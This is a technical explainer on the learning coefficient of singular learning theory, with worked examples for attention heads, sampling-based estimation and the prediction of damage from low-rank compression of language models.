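If the tolerance becomes 100 times stricter, the width along an ordinary direction shrinks to a tenth of what it was. It shrinks to about a third along a direction with a degeneracy of order 2, and doesn't change along a symmetry direction.

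These contributions can be added only if the directions are independent. In the two-weight model with a true slope of 0, $K = a^2b^2/2$. Moving either weight alone from $(0, 0)$ leaves $K$ unchanged, and moving both together has order 2. The correct coefficient is $\lambda = 1/2$ with $m = 2$, which no simple sum over these directions gives. With a true slope of 6, $\lambda$ is also 1/2, from one ordinary direction and one symmetry, even though the Fisher matrix has one zero eigenvalue instead of two.

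### Why counting small eigenvalues does not work

Three simple loss functions with weights $u$ and $w$ show the problem:

$$K_1 = u^2, \qquad K_2 = u^2 + w^4, \qquad K_3 = u^2 + 10^{-8}w^2$$

At the minimum, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0 for $K_1$ and $K_2$, and 2 and 0.00000002 for $K_3$. An analyst would count one flat direction in each, but $\lambda$ is 1/2 for $K_1$, 3/4 for $K_2$ and 1 for $K_3$. The Hessian contains only second derivatives, which at the minimum are zero both along a direction that is flat everywhere and along one where the loss rises as the fourth power. A tiny positive eigenvalue adds as much to $\lambda$ as a large one, because $\lambda$ describes the limit of unlimited data. If $w$ can vary by about 1, the second direction of $K_3$ starts to matter only at around 100 million examples.

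### An exact result for one attention head

In a September 2026 preprint on graph transformers, Varadarajan and colleagues work out $\lambda$ for a head in which only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are trainable. A graph transformer processes the nodes of a network instead of the words of a text, but it computes queries and keys with almost the same formulas. A "teacher" head with a known query–key product of rank $r$ generates the training labels, so an exact solution exists.

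If the teacher has full rank, $\lambda$ is half the functional dimension. With GPT-2's sizes that is $94{,}208 / 2 = 47{,}104$. For lower ranks, with $a = d - r$ and $s = d_{head} - r$, the result is

$$\lambda = \frac{r(2d - r)}{2} + \frac{as - \lfloor s^2/4 \rfloor}{2}$$

The first term comes from ordinary directions and the second from learned degeneracies. Putting in $d = 768$ and $d_{head} = 64$ gives the following numbers.

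| Rank of the teacher | Zero Hessian eigenvalues | Of these, symmetry directions | Half the Hessian's rank | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 47,104 | 47,104 |
| 32 | 50,176 | 3,072 | 24,064 | 35,712 |
| 0 | 98,304 | 0 | 0 | 24,064 |

At rank 32, the symmetry explains only 3,072 of the 50,176 zero eigenvalues. The Hessian is also zero along the other 47,104 directions, but they are not truly flat, and together they contribute 11,648 to $\lambda$. If they were independent directions of order 2, they would contribute 1/4 each, or 11,776 in total.

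The table also shows that subtracting $d_{head}^2$ from the parameter count is correct only at full rank. At lower rank, some changes of basis leave the weights unchanged, so the orbit has fewer than $d_{head}^2$ dimensions.

Varadarajan and colleagues prove that the coefficient $\lambda$ is the same everywhere on the orbit of these weights, whereas effective rank varies along it. Their proof also shows that the multiplicity $m$ is 1 at full rank, even with 4,096 symmetry directions, contrary to Shirodkar's claim that such directions add to $m$. Discrete symmetries, such as relabelling the nodes of a symmetric graph, do not change $\lambda$ either.

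The formula requires strong assumptions. One is that every change to the query–key product alters the attention weights on some input. This fails after a LayerNorm because the inputs never vary along the kernel direction, so some changes to the product add the same amount to all of a token's scores, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. The rank-deficient result also holds only where the unused columns of both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are zero. The preprint contains no experiments. In a trained language model, the product's small singular values are rarely exactly zero, so an analyst could not simply read $r$ from the spectrum and use the formula.

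### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

No such formula exists for a whole language model, so researchers estimate $\lambda$. The standard method, by Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025), draws random weights near the trained ones with probability proportional to $e^{-\tau K}$, where $\tau$ is large. The normalising constant of this distribution is

$$Z(\tau) = \int e^{-\tau K(\theta)}\, d\theta \;\approx\; C\,\tau^{-\lambda}(\log \tau)^{m-1}$$

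Differentiating $-\log Z$ with respect to $\tau$ gives the average of $K$ over the samples, which is therefore about $\lambda/\tau$. Multiplying the measured average by $\tau$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat\lambda = \tau\;\mathbb{E}[K]$$

This reproduces the contribution of each direction. The average of $K$ is $1/(2\tau)$ when $K = t^2$, $1/(4\tau)$ when $K = t^4$, and 0 along a symmetry direction.

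Researchers usually draw the samples by taking gradient steps with added noise and a pull towards the trained weights, which keeps the samples nearby. Shirodkar points out that the sampler needs tuning for every model and returns one number, without showing which directions produced it. A refined version restricts the sampling to part of the weights, such as one attention head.

The exact coefficient is the same for all equivalent weights, but estimates of it can differ. In the two-weight model, the largest stable step at $(2, 3)$ would be about 28,000 times too large at $(0.01, 600)$, because the largest Fisher eigenvalue is that much greater there. Varadarajan and colleagues propose using their exact values to test whether samplers work despite such differences, but they have not yet run the test.

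### Predicting damage from compression

Low-rank compression replaces a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. Testing each compressed version of a large model can take hours, so engineers would like to predict the damage from the weights. Mingxue Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, tried this on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. The most successful formulas use effective rank or the stable rank,

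$$\rho_s = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

multiplied by the share of parameters that the compression keeps. The table gives the best correlation between predicted and actual loss of accuracy, tested on measurements that the fit had left out. ASVD rescales the input channels by their typical activity before the decomposition, and SVD-LLM adjusts the shortened matrices afterwards to match the original outputs.

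| Compression method | All layers pooled | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.298 |
| ASVD | 0.773 | 0.890 | 0.839 |
| ASVD, ranks chosen by stable rank | 0.441 | 0.560 | 0.542 |
| SVD-LLM | 0.674 | 0.536 | 0.756 |

The best pooled formula for plain SVD contains no spectral statistic, even though plain SVD is the method that depends most directly on the spectrum. Predictions were much worse for perplexity, which depends on more than the ranking of the answers. The best pooled correlation for perplexity was 0.093.

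The high correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from 42 preset formulas and 20 that an automated search found. Leaving out one measurement at a time tests a formula's coefficients but does not correct for picking the best of so many formulas.

The explanation for the formula also has a gap. Keeping $k$ singular directions loses at least a share $1 - k/\rho_s$ of the matrix's squared size, so damage should rise with stable rank and fall as $k$ grows. But the formula multiplies stable rank by the share of parameters kept, so its prediction changes in the same direction when either one increases. Mingxue Xu describes this share as the aggressiveness of the compression, although the paper defines it as the fraction of parameters that remain.

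The bound applies to the error in one matrix, not to the damage to the head. Cutting the weaker direction removes 20% of the squared size of $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and only 0.0025% of the squared size of $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0.01)$, even though it damages the two equivalent heads equally.

File size is an equally indirect guide to what a model has learned. Mingxue Xu estimates that weights stored in 16 bits contain about 10 to 12 bits of entropy each, and cites an estimate by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) that GPT-style models memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Most of the entropy is in the weights' trailing digits, which are close to random.

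### Ranking directions by their effect on the loss

The better compression methods rank directions by more than the singular values of the weights. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash et al., ICML 2026) makes two corrections.

The first accounts for the inputs. For a matrix $W$ acting on a matrix $X$ whose columns are activations from sample text, it finds a matrix $S$ with $SS^T = XX^T$ and decomposes $WS$ instead of $W$. Discarding singular values of $WS$ then causes a squared output error exactly equal to the sum of the squares of the discarded values. If $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and the second input is typically ten times as large as the first, $WS$ is proportional to $\mathrm{diag}(2, 10)$, which reverses the order of the two directions.

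The second correction accounts for the rest of the model. For each singular value $\sigma_i$ of $WS$, Abbasi and colleagues compute its sensitivity $g_i$, the rate at which the loss changes with $\sigma_i$. Removing the direction should change the loss by about

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\sigma_i\, g_i$$

Suppose the next candidates in two different matrices have singular values of 2 and 10 and sensitivities of −0.3 and −0.01. Removing the first should raise the loss by 0.6 and removing the second by 0.1, so the second is the better one to cut, even though its singular value is larger. The estimate can also be negative, meaning that removal should lower the loss. The algorithm alternates between candidates with positive and negative estimates to keep the total predicted change in loss near zero. Abbasi and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier SVD methods on models of up to 30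 billion parameters.

This loss estimate also avoids the ambiguity of the lopsided head. When the second entry of $W_Q$ shrinks from 1 to 0.01 and that of $W_K$ grows from 1 to 100, the loss becomes 100 times as sensitive to the $W_Q$ entry, so the product of size and sensitivity stays the same. However, *Zero Sum SVD* uses the estimate only to choose between matrices. Within a matrix, it still removes the smallest singular value of $WS$ first, and for $W_Q$ that order depends on the basis inside the head.

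First-order estimates also fail at an exact minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero and so every $\Delta L_i$ is zero, even though removing directions would damage the model. The method works because a pretrained model is not at an exact minimum on the sample text, but the estimates therefore depend partly on which text the engineer chose.

### When effective rank predicts well

Effective rank can still be a practical predictor. Models trained with the same recipe tend to end at similar points on their orbits, so effective rank can track a real difference between them, as it did in *Spectral Weight Decay*. An engineer who compresses many models from one training pipeline has little reason to stop using a statistic that works and takes little compute.

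A fixed recipe makes the effective rank of $W_Q$ repeatable, but it can still differ from the effective rank of the query–key product. Take two perfectly balanced heads of width 64. The first head's product has one singular value of 1 and 63 of 0.0001, and the second's has 1 and 0.1 with the rest zero. The products have effective ranks of 1.07 and 1.36. Because the heads are balanced, the singular values of $W_Q$ are the square roots of the product's, which gives effective ranks of 9.7 and 1.7. The two statistics rank the heads in opposite orders, and only a test on real models can show which better predicts the damage from compression.

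Such a test should leave whole models out of the fit, and preferably whole training recipes. If the formula was fitted to other compressed versions of the tested model, a good correlation does not show that it will work for a model trained with a different weight decay. For that model, the engineer would have to measure the damage at a few compression levels and refit the formula.
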